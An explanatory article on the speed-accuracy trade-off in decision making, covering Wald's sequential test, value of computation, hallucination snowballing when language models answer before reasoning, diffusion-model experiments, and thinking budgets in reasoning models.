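# Speed versus accuracy in machine reasoning, and the risk of acting before checking

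## Why time buys accuracy, and what it means to commit too early

The speed–accuracy trade-off is the relation between how long a system takes to decide and how often it decides correctly. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviewed the research and found the pattern in insects, rodents and primates. Machines show it too. A chess program usually plays better moves when it has more time, and a language model tends to solve more arithmetic problems when it writes out its working first.

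*Toward a unified view of the speed-accuracy trade-off* (Standage, Wang and colleagues, 2015) observes that hasty decisions are often poor and that accurate ones do no good if they take too long. When a machine only answers questions, haste usually results in a wrong sentence. Haste can do much more harm when the machine steers a car or is an agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. Such a machine can act on a wrong belief and cause a collision or delete a database before anyone has checked that belief.

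Deliberation here means the computation a system does on a question before it settles on an answer. Commitment is the point after which an answer, plan or action can no longer be revised in practice.

### Sequential sampling

The simplest account of why deliberation helps comes from statistics. Evidence arrives piece by piece, each piece is unreliable, and the system keeps a tally until one side leads by enough. Statisticians call this method the sequential probability ratio test. Abraham Wald worked out the theory during the Second World War for quality control in factories, and his *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) was its first full published treatment.

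Suppose a system must choose between A and B, which are equally likely at the start. Each observation points to the true answer 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the system stops when one side leads by k observations. Then:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + (0.3/0.7)^k)

mean number of observations = k × (2 × accuracy − 1) / 0.4

The first formula converts the odds on A into a probability. If the system stops with A ahead by k, observations that point opposite ways cancel in pairs, leaving k observations for A. Each of these is 0.7/0.3 times as likely if A is true as if B is true, so the odds on A are (0.7/0.3)^k to one. For the second formula, the final lead is k towards the truth when the system is right and k away from it when the system is wrong, so it averages k × (2 × accuracy − 1) towards the truth. Each observation moves the lead towards the truth by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average,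 so dividing the average final lead by 0.4 gives the average number of observations.

| Lead required (k) | Accuracy | Mean observations | Points of accuracy gained per extra observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1 | 20 (against a blind guess) |
| 2 | 84% | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 93% | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 97% | 9.3 | 1.4 |

From k = 2 onwards, each further step takes about three additional observations and adds roughly half as much accuracy as the step before.

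A system can reach a given accuracy with fewer observations if it stops when the evidence is clear. One that always takes 11 observations and goes with the majority is right 92.2% of the time. The rule with a lead of 3 is right slightly more often, 92.7% of the time, and needs only 6.4 observations on average, because it stops early on easy runs and continues longer on hard ones. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proves the general result that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

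Psychologists use a continuous version, the drift-diffusion model. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, compared six models of two-way choice and showed that all but one reduce to it under suitable settings. The accumulated evidence x changes by dx = A dt + c dW, where A is the average rate at which evidence favours the right answer, c is the strength of the noise and dW is a random jolt. The response comes when x reaches +z or −z. This gives:

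error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2Az/c²))

mean decision time = (z/A) × tanh(Az/c²)

These are the two earlier formulas again, with the threshold z in the place of the lead k.

Real animals do something like this, if not very efficiently. In *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus*, 32 rats watched flashes of light, 75% of which fell on the side with the reward, and could answer whenever they liked. Over more than 514,000 trials they chose correctly 75.8% of the time, with a median response time of 0.95 seconds, and most of them did better when they waited longer. (A perfect observer would score 75% from a single flash.)

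*Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* points out that every decision process strikes some balance between speed and accuracy, whether or not anyone chose it. So when one model answers faster and makes more errors than another, neither its speed nor its accuracy shows whether it is less capable or just has a lower threshold for answering.

### When more time does not help

The calculations above assume that evidence points the right way on average, but sometimes it doesn't. Suppose that in one case out of twenty, a faulty sensor or a misleading document makes 70% of the observations favour the wrong answer. Accuracy then climbs towards 95% as k rises, but never passes it. In the misleading cases, extra observations make matters slightly worse because the system becomes more likely to choose the wrong answer.

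Bogacz and colleagues derive the general form of this limit. If the drift A varies from trial to trial with mean m and standard deviation s, the error rate cannot fall below Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a mean twice the standard deviation, the minimum error rate is about 2.3%, however long the system waits. Only evidence from another source can reduce it further. Deliberation therefore differs from verification, which tests a conclusion against something other than the reasoning that produced it, such as a tool output, a calculation or a second source.

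A subtler failure occurs when the tally feeds back on itself. Bogacz and colleagues also study the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model, which adds a term λx to the drift, where x is the current tally. When λ is positive, an existing lead tends to grow, so early inputs count for more than late ones. An unlucky start can then carry the system to the wrong threshold before later evidence has much effect. This is probably the closest the mathematics comes to describing a mind that commits too early. Raising the threshold reduces errors only up to a point. With a drift of 2.19 and noise of 1, values fitted to one human participant, their formula gives a minimum error rate of about 4% for λ = 3 and 10% for λ = 6. At λ = 0, the error rate goes to zero as the threshold rises.

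### Anytime algorithms and the value of computation

Wald's test determines when to stop gathering observations. In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers faced the related problem of when a program should stop reasoning about the information it already has.

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, considered planners that must respond to events with varying amounts of time to prepare. Computer scientists had long made concessions to hard problems, such as accepting an answer within some factor of the best one. Dean and Boddy thought this was a small concession that didn't address the real difficulty, since even an efficient algorithm may finish after the event. They proposed "anytime algorithms", which can stop at any moment and return a result whose usefulness depends on how long they have run. For example, a delivery planner might begin with any legal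 route and keep swapping stops to shorten it. It would return a mediocre route if interrupted after a second and a better one if interrupted after a minute. A planner that builds its route only in the last step has nothing to return if the van leaves early.

A reasoner with an answer ready must still decide whether to use it now or keep computing. Horvitz (1987, posted online in 2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, argued that a reasoner with limited resources should weigh the benefits of further computation against the drawbacks of acting on a partial result. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald formalized this tradeoff in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the decision if the system performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost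 of the computing. Once no computation has positive value, the system should stop and take the action that looks best.

The case of one last computation followed directly by action shows how the definition works:

value = (expected utility of the best action after the computation) − (expected utility of the best action now) − cost

If the same action would come out best whatever the computation revealed, the first two terms are equal on average and the value is negative. Even if more thought would reduce uncertainty, it is worthwhile only if it may change the action and the expected gain from the change exceeds the loss from the delay.

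The phrase "continues optimally" matters because an observation that is useless by itself can be useful as the first of two. In the example where each observation is right 70% of the time, suppose that A leads by 1, so the system would be right 70% of the time if it answered now. One more observation will either raise the lead to 2 or bring it back to a tie. Neither outcome makes B the better choice, so a system that considers only the next observation will stop and answer A. Two more observations could put B in front, and answering with the majority after both raises accuracy to 78.4%. If avoiding an error is worth 50 observations, that gain is worth about 4.2 observations and requires only 2, so the system stopped too early even though it calculated the value of the next observation correctly.

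People use a short-sighted rule because the full calculation is usually infeasible. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) treats the result of a thought as information from inside the system, valued the way economists value information from outside, and notes that finding the best sequence of thoughts is intractable. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) lists approximations, including the one-step rule. Such approximations can still beat a system that does not reason about its reasoning. Hardly any real system computes the value of computation, so it is best treated as a standard for judging stopping rules.

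### How a language model spends time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, it passes the text so far through the same fixed stack of layers, whether the question is easy or hard. The model can perform more steps in sequence by writing more tokens before it answers. This text is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

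*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses complexity theory to compare transformers, the network design behind most current language models, when they answer at once and when they write intermediate tokens first. A transformer of constant depth that stores its numbers with limited precision and answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial. With even lower precision, the transformer can solve only problems in a smaller class, AC⁰. If it first writes T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve, provided that its internal representation grows with the logarithm of the input length.

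The experiments in the same paper fit the theory. Written steps greatly raised accuracy on tasks that are hard to split into parallel parts, most of all in networks with few layers. One task was repeated squaring, in which each result is the input to the next. Another was composing permutations, which is like following a row of cups through a long series of swaps. There seems to be no quick way to find the final order, but each step is easy for a system that writes down the order after every swap.

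*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the usual proof for such results. The intermediate tokens record the state of a simulated machine and the contents of its tape, and each pass through the network carries out one step. With no limit on the number of tokens, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In the most general version, the number of steps is not fixed in advance. The model computes when to stop and ends the computation by producing a special token.

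These theorems are about what a network could do with some setting of its weights. They don't establish that training finds that setting, or that a given trace records the computation that produced the answer. Extra steps also don't have to appear as text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses designs that add serial steps by feeding internal states back through the layers.

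The analogy with sequential sampling is also limited because Wald's system receives a fresh, independent observation at each step, while a language model that thinks for longer usually works on the same prompt. Every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. A correct intermediate conclusion, such as a subtotal, helps with later steps, but the model also builds on a wrong one unless it goes back and corrects it, and the effect can resemble a positive λ. The model gets fresh evidence when it calls a tool, opens a file or asks the user a question. Opening a file may therefore be more useful than spending ten thousand tokens reasoning about what it probably contains.

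*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates fast and slow thinking in people with a driver avoiding a sudden obstacle and a saver choosing a retirement investment. The comparison is useful for machine reasoning because it shows that the right amount of thought depends on the problem. It is misleading if it suggests two separate faculties. A standard language model produces short and long answers with the same network, one token at a time, so a longer trace doesn't add an independent reasoner to check the first answer.

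### Three kinds of error

People who complain about haste in machines tend to lump together failures that need different remedies. Suppose a program controls the points at a railway junction.

The program may weigh all the evidence it has and still wrongly judge that the approaching train is a freight train when it is an express. More deliberation may help if the program stopped when the evidence only slightly favored that conclusion, or if it skipped a step in its reasoning. It will not help if the evidence is misleading.

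The program may also identify the train correctly but set the points after the train has passed. Such a decision may be stale, meaning that it was right for the situation when the program began to think but is wrong for the present one. More deliberation makes this error more likely.

A program may also act on a claim it could have checked. For example, it may read in the timetable that a track is empty and switch a train onto it, although a sensor beside the track would have detected a stationary wagon within a second. The program's reasoning from the timetable may be flawless, but another hour of it would not have revealed the wagon, because that required a reading from a different source.

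The sensor case is the clearest example of premature commitment, which means committing before getting evidence that was available, would have changed the decision, and was worth the time it took to get. All three conditions must hold. If there was no sensor, the program had no evidence to get. If the reading would not have changed the decision, the program lost nothing by skipping it. If reading the sensor took ten minutes and a runaway train was two minutes away, the check was not worth the delay.

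A bad outcome alone therefore doesn't prove that a system committed too early. In the example with 70% observations, a system that stops at a lead of 3 is wrong about 7% of the time, and for some trade-offs between delay and error that is the best available policy. A good outcome also doesn't prove that a system checked enough. A program that switches trains without reading the sensor will usually cause no harm, because most tracks are empty most of the time.

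### Why sentences and actions need different stopping rules

A system can often correct a wrong sentence after the user objects, or in the next paragraph, with only some time lost, unless somebody has already acted on it. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only with great difficulty. Evidence can improve the decision to take such an action only if it arrives beforehand.

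The sequential model puts numbers on the difference. Count the cost of an error in observations, and choose the lead that minimises the average total of observations taken and errors paid for:

| Cost of an error, in observations | Best lead | Accuracy | Mean observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 70% | 1 |
| 50 | 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 99.7% | 17.4 |

If an error is as bad as having to make 10 observations, the best system makes only one observation before it commits. When the stakes rise twentyfold, from 50 observations to 1,000, it makes not quite three times as many. The extra observations are few compared with the loss they guard against, at least while the evidence is sound. If the evidence misleads in one case in twenty, the system can't reach 99.7% accuracy, however large a lead it waits for. It then needs a check from another source or a way to abstain, either by declining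 to act or by asking for help.

How long a system should gather evidence depends on its goal. Bogacz and colleagues distinguish a system that minimises a weighted sum of decision time and errors from one that maximises its rate of reward, or correct answers per unit of time. The second goal can favour speed heavily. Suppose the system earns a point for each right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and waits the length of 20 observations between questions. Its best lead is then only 2, so it is wrong about one time in six. That may be a good policy for a quiz, but if the system were then connected to a database, it would keep a threshold chosen for a setting where a wrong answer only meant missing a point.

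Wald's test has two boundaries, so the designer can set different thresholds for acting and for holding back. Suppose a system whose observations are each right 70% of the time acts when the observations in favour of acting lead by 7, and holds back when those against lead by 2. When restraint is correct, it wrongly acts in about 0.2% of cases and needs about 5 observations on average. But when action is correct, it wrongly holds back about 18% of the time. That is probably a good trade-off for deleting a customer's files, since the owner can repeat the request. For a car with a pedestrian in front of it, holding back means not braking, and that can't be undone either.

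## Models that state the answer before the reasoning

A language model that opens its reply with the answer commits to it about as early as it can. If the first word is "Yes", the model chose it in a single pass through its layers, and any reasoning that follows comes too late to affect the choice.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, measured how answering before reasoning affected the accuracy of two OpenAI models of the time, GPT-4 and ChatGPT. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. The second asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college. Each question in the third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of them led from one named city to another. GPT-4 opened with Yes or No in 95.7%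 of its replies and ChatGPT in 98.4%. Average accuracy was 16.6% for GPT-4 and 39.9% for ChatGPT.

Every wrong answer came with a justification, such as a pair of factors, a senator's name or a route. The researchers took the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session, without the original answer. GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims as false, and ChatGPT 67%. A hallucination is a plausible false statement. Zhang and colleagues call it snowballed when it supports an earlier false statement and the model can identify it as false on its own.

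| Question set | Correct answer | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims recognised | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | always Yes | 374 of 500 | 346 | 339 of 500 | 125 |
| Senators | always No | 435 of 500 | 323 | 153 of 500 | 98 |
| Flights | always No | 442 of 500 | 417 | 410 of 500 | 396 |

ChatGPT's 67% averages three very different rates. It recognised 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its false factors, so on the primes it usually made the same mistake again in the new session. (The average should perhaps be 66%, since 98 of 153 is 64% and the paper prints 68.6%.)

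### Three justifications

When the researchers asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 incorrectly answered no, then gave 13 × 745 as the factorization. That product is 9685, and checking the last digits is enough to catch the error, since 3 × 5 ends in 5. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

Proving that 9677 is prime by trial division means testing all 25 primes below its square root, but refuting the claim that it equals 13 × 745 takes one multiplication. The model could have done that check, which would have disproved its stated reason for the answer, though it would not by itself have shown that the answer was wrong.

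The other two sets produced similar justifications. GPT-4 answered that a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. It correctly wrote that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College, but added that he later attended Pennsylvania's law school. In a new session, it answered that his alma mater was Bowdoin, not Pennsylvania. In a flight question, GPT-4 gave a five-leg route from city F to city I. Four of the legs were on the list of flights, but it invented the other, from K to G, to connect two groups of cities that had no flight between them.

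In both replies, most of the justification is true, but the stated answer depends on the false part. Errors from ignorance alone would probably be more scattered. However, the researchers picked these examples and did not measure how often the stated answer depended on the false part.

### What the accuracy figures measure

All the questions in a set had the same correct answer. The researchers chose this design so that every mistake would produce a specific claim they could check, and it works well for that. But it also means that the accuracy figures mostly measure which way each model leaned. A program that always answered "Yes" would score 100% on the primes and 0% on the other two sets, while random guessing would score about 50% on all three. GPT-4 scored far below 50%, so it must have leaned strongly towards "not prime" and towards "yes, such a senator exists". If it leaned that way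 regardless of the correct answer, it would have scored about 50% on questions with an even mix of correct answers.

Later results fit this reading. The expanded conference version, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024), includes results from March 2024, after OpenAI had updated both models. GPT-4's error rate had risen from 75% to 99% on the primes and fallen from 87% to 53% on the senators. It seems more likely that GPT-4 had changed which answer it favoured than that it had become much worse at arithmetic while learning more about senators.

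The recognition test has a related weakness on the primes. Because 9677 is prime, No is the wrong answer to "Is 9677 prime?" but the correct answer to "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" A model that said No to every question about numbers would therefore get every prime wrong and then appear to recognise every false factor. The flight questions don't have this problem, because the model's wrong answer was Yes and it had to say No to recognise the error. GPT-4 still recognised 94% of its false flight claims, so that set is the best evidence of the three.

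### Why one step is not enough

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing on questions where the model tends to answer first and where finding the answer takes more sequential steps than the network can perform in one pass.

The argument for the second property comes from computational complexity. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰. Deciding whether two points in a network are connected is complete for L, the class of problems a computer can solve with working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's size. "Complete" means that a TC⁰ solution to this problem would yield a TC⁰ solution to every problem in L. If a transformer could judge connectivity in one step for networks of any size, TC⁰ and L would therefore be the same class.

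Most complexity theorists doubt that they are the same, but nobody has proved it. The argument for primes also assumes that testing a number for primality takes more memory than L allows. Mathematicians know that a computer can do the test in polynomial time, but they haven't proved that it needs that much memory. If it doesn't, the argument does not exclude a one-step test.

The theorem also concerns inputs that grow without limit, and Zhang and colleagues say that it applies only above some level of hardness, so it doesn't show that 14 cities are too many. A large network could in principle memorise all 2,262 primes below 20,000. The argument doesn't cover the senator questions, which require the model to search its memory for a state's senators and recall where each of them studied. The theory therefore makes failure in one step unsurprising, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 had to fail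 on these questions.

### Why the explanation follows the answer

A model that starts with a wrong word tends not to correct it in the next sentence, because the word stays in the model's input and training favours continuations that fit the text so far. In ordinary prose, a "No" is usually followed by a reason for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest in the 2024 version that published writing makes this worse, because authors remove their mistakes before publication. A model trained on such writing sees few examples of an answer being withdrawn. GPT-4 retracted an answer in only a limited number of cases.

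Changing how the model picks its words made little difference. Raising the temperature, which makes each word choice more random, left GPT-4's error rate at about 82%. The 2024 version also tested Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with beam search, which keeps several candidate replies and can drop one that started badly. With ten candidates, errors fell on questions about primes and rose on those about senators, and the average error rate stayed at 66.7%.

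In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) list snowballing as one of many causes of false statements. They put more weight on training and grading, which give a lucky guess full marks and "I don't know" none. This is compatible with the snowballing account, since it explains why a model guesses at all and snowballing explains the sentences that follow the guess. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give only the number, if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. The instruction left no room to spell the word out, and the model did not abstain.

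### What "think step by step" repaired

One remedy is to have the model reason before it answers. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 1,251 to 58 out of 1,500, and ChatGPT's fell from 902 to 141. With this prompt, neither model made any errors on the senator questions.

After the change, GPT-4 made 58 errors, and 55 of them (about 95%) still contained a claim that it could recognise as false. Before the change, 1,086 of its wrong answers had contained such claims, so the high percentage does not mean the remedy failed. The remaining errors show that a model can also snowball from a mistake in the middle of its working, not only from an opening "Yes". In one flight question, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when there were only two, and then used the nonexistent third flight in its route.

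The design of the questions probably makes the remedy look more effective than it is. In all three sets, the correct answer is that a factor, senator or route doesn't exist, so a model that searches carelessly and finds nothing is still marked correct. Zhang and colleagues saw some right answers that rested on invalid reasoning. Questions where a factor or route does exist would have shown how much of the improvement came from sound searching.

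The 2024 version also showed the remedy's limits. The phrase did not help Llama 2, whose average error rate was 66.7% without it and 66.9% with it. The researchers then wrote composite questions, such as ones about three numbers or three pairs of cities at once. Even with the phrase, GPT-4 got 57% of these wrong and ChatGPT 60%. The researchers read the replies and found that the models were again committing to an answer before working it out.

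The gain in these results has two possible explanations. A model that thinks step by step does more computation before it answers, and it also writes its reasoning without an answer already in the text. To separate these effects, an experimenter has to keep the amount of computation fixed and change only when the answer becomes final, which is hard to do in a model that writes from left to right.

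### A test in models that write in any order

Masked diffusion language models make it possible. Such a model begins with a row of blank positions, called the canvas, and fills it as follows:

1. The network reads the question and the whole canvas, and predicts a token for every blank.
2. It keeps the predictions in which it has most confidence and blanks the rest again.
3. It repeats the process with the kept tokens as part of the text, until no blanks remain.

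With 512 positions and 512 steps, the model keeps one token per step, and in the standard procedure a kept token never changes. The model can therefore keep the final line of a solution while the working above it is still blank, and fill in the reasoning around that answer in later steps.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, recorded the step at which each token became permanent. They call a response answer-first if the answer was fixed before the median token of the reasoning displayed ahead of it. On 1,069 grade-school arithmetic problems, 15.9% of responses from the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA-8B were answer-first when the prompt specified only how to finish the reply. Adding "Let's think step by step", the phrase that made GPT-4 reason before answering, raised the share to 24.5% and lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%. On harder competition problems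 with a 512-position canvas, 73.9% of responses were answer-first, and the share rose with difficulty, from 36% at the easiest level to 92% at the hardest.

The researchers then restricted the model to filling positions near the leftmost blank, so it had to write roughly in reading order. On the arithmetic problems with the plain prompt, this corrected 59.5% of the answer-first errors and 16.4% of the others. The difference is suggestive, but the answer-first problems may have differed from the rest in other ways.

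The controlled experiment deals with that objection. Yeom and colleagues turned 640 arithmetic problems into multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model had 280 blanks for reasoning and one slot reserved for the letter of the answer. In one condition, the model couldn't fill the answer slot until step 140, about halfway through. In the comparison condition, the researchers instead blocked a single reasoning token that the model would otherwise have fixed at almost the same time as the answer, also until step 140. Both conditions therefore delayed one position for equally long and left the total number of steps unchanged.

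| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Gain over reasoning delay, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 2.5 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 2.2 |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | 13.9 |

The amount of computation was the same, so the gain came from the timing of the final answer. Compared with no delay, holding back the answer removed about a quarter of the errors in the two LLaDA models and a third in Dream-7B. Dream-7B's gain looks much larger than the others' partly because it had many more errors to correct.

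The experiment still leaves part of the snowballing account untested, because delaying the answer changes two things at once. The answer can draw on reasoning already on the canvas, and the reasoning can develop without being influenced by an early answer. A model could show the same gain just from reading its own working before choosing a letter, even if early answers never distorted its reasoning.

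The reserved slot is a further limitation, because it seems to have encouraged the behaviour that the delay corrected. LLaDA-8B settled on its answer in the reserved slot about 2% of the way through the process, compared with 23% when it wrote freely on the competition problems. For Dream-7B the figures were 0.7% and 42%. The tasks differed as well as the format. All three models also have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial systems.

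In some models, answering before reasoning does less harm when the output is longer. With a 256-position canvas, writing in reading order improved LLaDA-8B's accuracy on the competition problems by 9.3 points. With 1,024 positions, the gain was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Without this restriction, the model put 80% of its reasoning after the answer on the short canvas but only 2% on the long one. Part of the harm from answering early therefore came from wasting limited space. LLaDA-1.5 still gained 4.9 points on the long canvas, so more space does not always remove the problem. Dream-7B gained 5.3 points, but most of that came from 54 responses that filled the whole canvas and were all wrong. On two sets of programming tasks, writing in reading order brought no measurable benefit, perhaps because a program has no short answer that the model can decide separately from the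 reasoning.

### When answering first costs little

A diffusion model can also settle on its answer after working out the reasoning, even when the answer is printed first. In *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), prompts asked for the answer at the top of the reply. Qwen, which writes from left to right, lost up to about 67% of its accuracy in relative terms. LLaDA lost 4%, because it could leave the answer blank while it filled in the reasoning below.

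On some tasks, even left-to-right models lose little accuracy by answering before they reason. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested fact checking, with models giving their verdict on a claim either before or after justifying it. Changing the order moved the accuracy of three models by less than three points each. LLaDA-8B settled its verdict within the first few steps in either order. Its accuracy fell from 86.2% with no forced deliberation to 71.9% when it had to go through 90% of its 64 reasoning tokens before answering. The same model did better at arithmetic when it had to delay its answer. An arithmetic answer depends on intermediate results, but a verdict on a claim may depend mostly on what the model can take in at once. If so, forcing the model to write more first adds more chances for error than information.

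*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) contains a clearer case against reasoning first. On a set of 500 image questions, asking for the answer before the justification changed 39 predictions. It fixed 29 errors and introduced 8, apparently because reasoning first had led the model to tempting wrong options. Reasoning first can also use up the length limit before the model answers, as happened in 16 of 500 replies from another model in the same paper.

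### Whether newer models still do it

No one appears to have published a repeat of the full 2023 test on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which write a long trace before they answer. In the latest run, from March 2024, GPT-4 got 75.9% of the questions wrong and recognised 93.4% of its false claims. It is therefore unclear whether the effect persists in its original form, although several related results are relevant.

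The questions have become much easier for models. *GraphOmni* (2025) includes connectivity problems at three levels of difficulty, on which the OpenAI reasoning model o4-mini scored 98%, 99% and 92%, against 66% to 71% for random answers. Claude 3.5, which was not a reasoning model, did as well or better, scoring at least 97% at every level. Models probably no longer have very low accuracy on small flight maps, at least when they can write out their working. When a prompt forbids this, low accuracy can return, as Qwen's losses show. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that requiring the conclusion first cancelled the benefit of a prompt designed to structure the reasoning.

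Even when a model writes the trace first, it may already have settled on an answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) could often predict the final answer from a model's internal activity before the trace began. The trace can also contain invented details. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) gave reasoning models graph-colouring puzzles, in which linked points must have different colours. Every model with a visible trace invented links in at least some replies, and these often accounted for a wrong claim that no colouring existed. The models also caught many of these mistakes before they finished, which GPT-4 had rarely done in 2023.

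False statements still tend to come in runs. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked long answers from small open models claim by claim. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The title makes this sound worse than it is, because larger models made fewer errors in both situations. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29% over the same range, which implies that the chance after an unsupported one fell from about 80% to 50%, so the gap between the two chances widened.

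Larger and newer models also remain sensitive to false statements supplied by someone else. *PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models on science and programming questions with either a true or a false statement added. The false statements lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and by 16.9 points for GPT-5.2, and the models seldom both corrected the statement and reached the right answer. Because the experimenters planted these statements, the result shows how models treat errors in their context, whatever the source.

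*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) is the closest recent counterpart to the 2023 recognition test. It compares how well a model corrects an error in its own output with how well it corrects the same error from an outside source. The shortfall, termed a blind spot, was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5% over 14 open models, and reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Most of these models could evidently correct the error, but they rarely started to without a prompt.

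## Reasoning models and the choice of when to stop thinking

Grok read eye charts with 64.1% accuracy in 8 seconds and 96.6% accuracy in 85 seconds. GPT scored 97.0% on the same charts in its fast mode and 93.3% in its slower thinking mode. These results come from *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026), which tested four commercial models through their ordinary chat apps. Six of the seven charts showed 61 copies of the letter E, each turned to face left, right, up or down, and the model had to give the direction of every letter.

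Grok's fast mode tended to answer "right", the direction a printed E faces. These answers made up 73% of its errors, and thinking mode removed most of them. GPT already had a nearly perfect score, so it had little room to improve. In thinking mode, 80% of its errors were "up" answers, apparently because it had begun to misread the right-facing chart, the easiest of the set. Wasif and colleagues suspect that extra reasoning sometimes overturned a correct first judgement. Thinking mode added 21.4 points for Gemini and 2.6 for Claude.

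The operators timed the trials with a stopwatch, so the times include handling the chart and waiting for the reply to print. GPT took 70 seconds in fast mode, not much less than Grok took in thinking mode, and 104 seconds in thinking mode. "Fast" and "thinking" are product settings, and the amount of reasoning behind them differs between companies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time. It does show that choosing the same setting can have opposite results in two products.

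### How models learned to think at length

OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, made reasoning models prominent, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*. Both relied on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, the program can check the final answer or run the code. If trying another route or rechecking a step leads to more right answers, the model does it more often, and its reasoning traces grow longer.

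A score that depends only on the answer is the same whether the model used 500 tokens or 5,000, so it does little to encourage short reasoning. Some developers change the score to correct for this. S-GRPO, a method in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, gives a correct answer a higher score if it came from an earlier stopping point.

The survey also prints a trace from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, that shows the problem. The model had to find the number that, multiplied by 997, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1,000. It found 333 and multiplied back to get 332,001, which confirmed the answer. It then restated the answer, derived it again by a different method, and restated it once more. Deliberating after it has stopped helping is called overthinking. Here it only wasted time, but it can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

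### Setting and enforcing a budget

A thinking budget limits how much a model may reason before it answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the different forms these budgets took in models of 2025. For Claude and open models, the researchers set a maximum number of tokens, such as 1,024 or 4,096. OpenAI's o-series models offered low, medium and high effort settings, but no way to turn thinking off. Claude had an off switch, and the researchers got the same effect in open models by starting the reply with an empty thinking section, so that the model went straight to its answer.

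A budget of this kind only partly controls how much a model writes. Models wrote more when the researchers asked for more, but the requested and actual lengths were only modestly related.

A forced cut-off is stricter. The software running the model inserts the marker that normally ends the thinking section, and the model must answer from what it has written so far. Even then, the model may keep reasoning in its answer. When Nguyen and colleagues cut Qwen3.5-4B off early, nearly half of its answers contained signs of continued reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b showed almost none. They detected these signs mostly by searching for words such as "wait" and "hmm", which can also appear in a finished answer.

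### Where more thinking helps

The same audit compared five open models from 2025 and 2026 with thinking off and with up to 32,000 tokens of thinking. The mathematics and science questions ranged from grade-school problems to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The code problems came from programming contests, and the factual questions tested whether models repeat or recognise false statements.

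| Model | Mathematics and science: off → full | Code: off → full | Factual questions: off → full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.7% → 59.0% | 27.8% → 41.5% | 52.5% → 55.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 38.1% → 82.4% | 38.5% → 51.0% | 53.6% → 61.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.9% → 80.2% | 25.4% → 42.4% | 52.4% → 56.9% |
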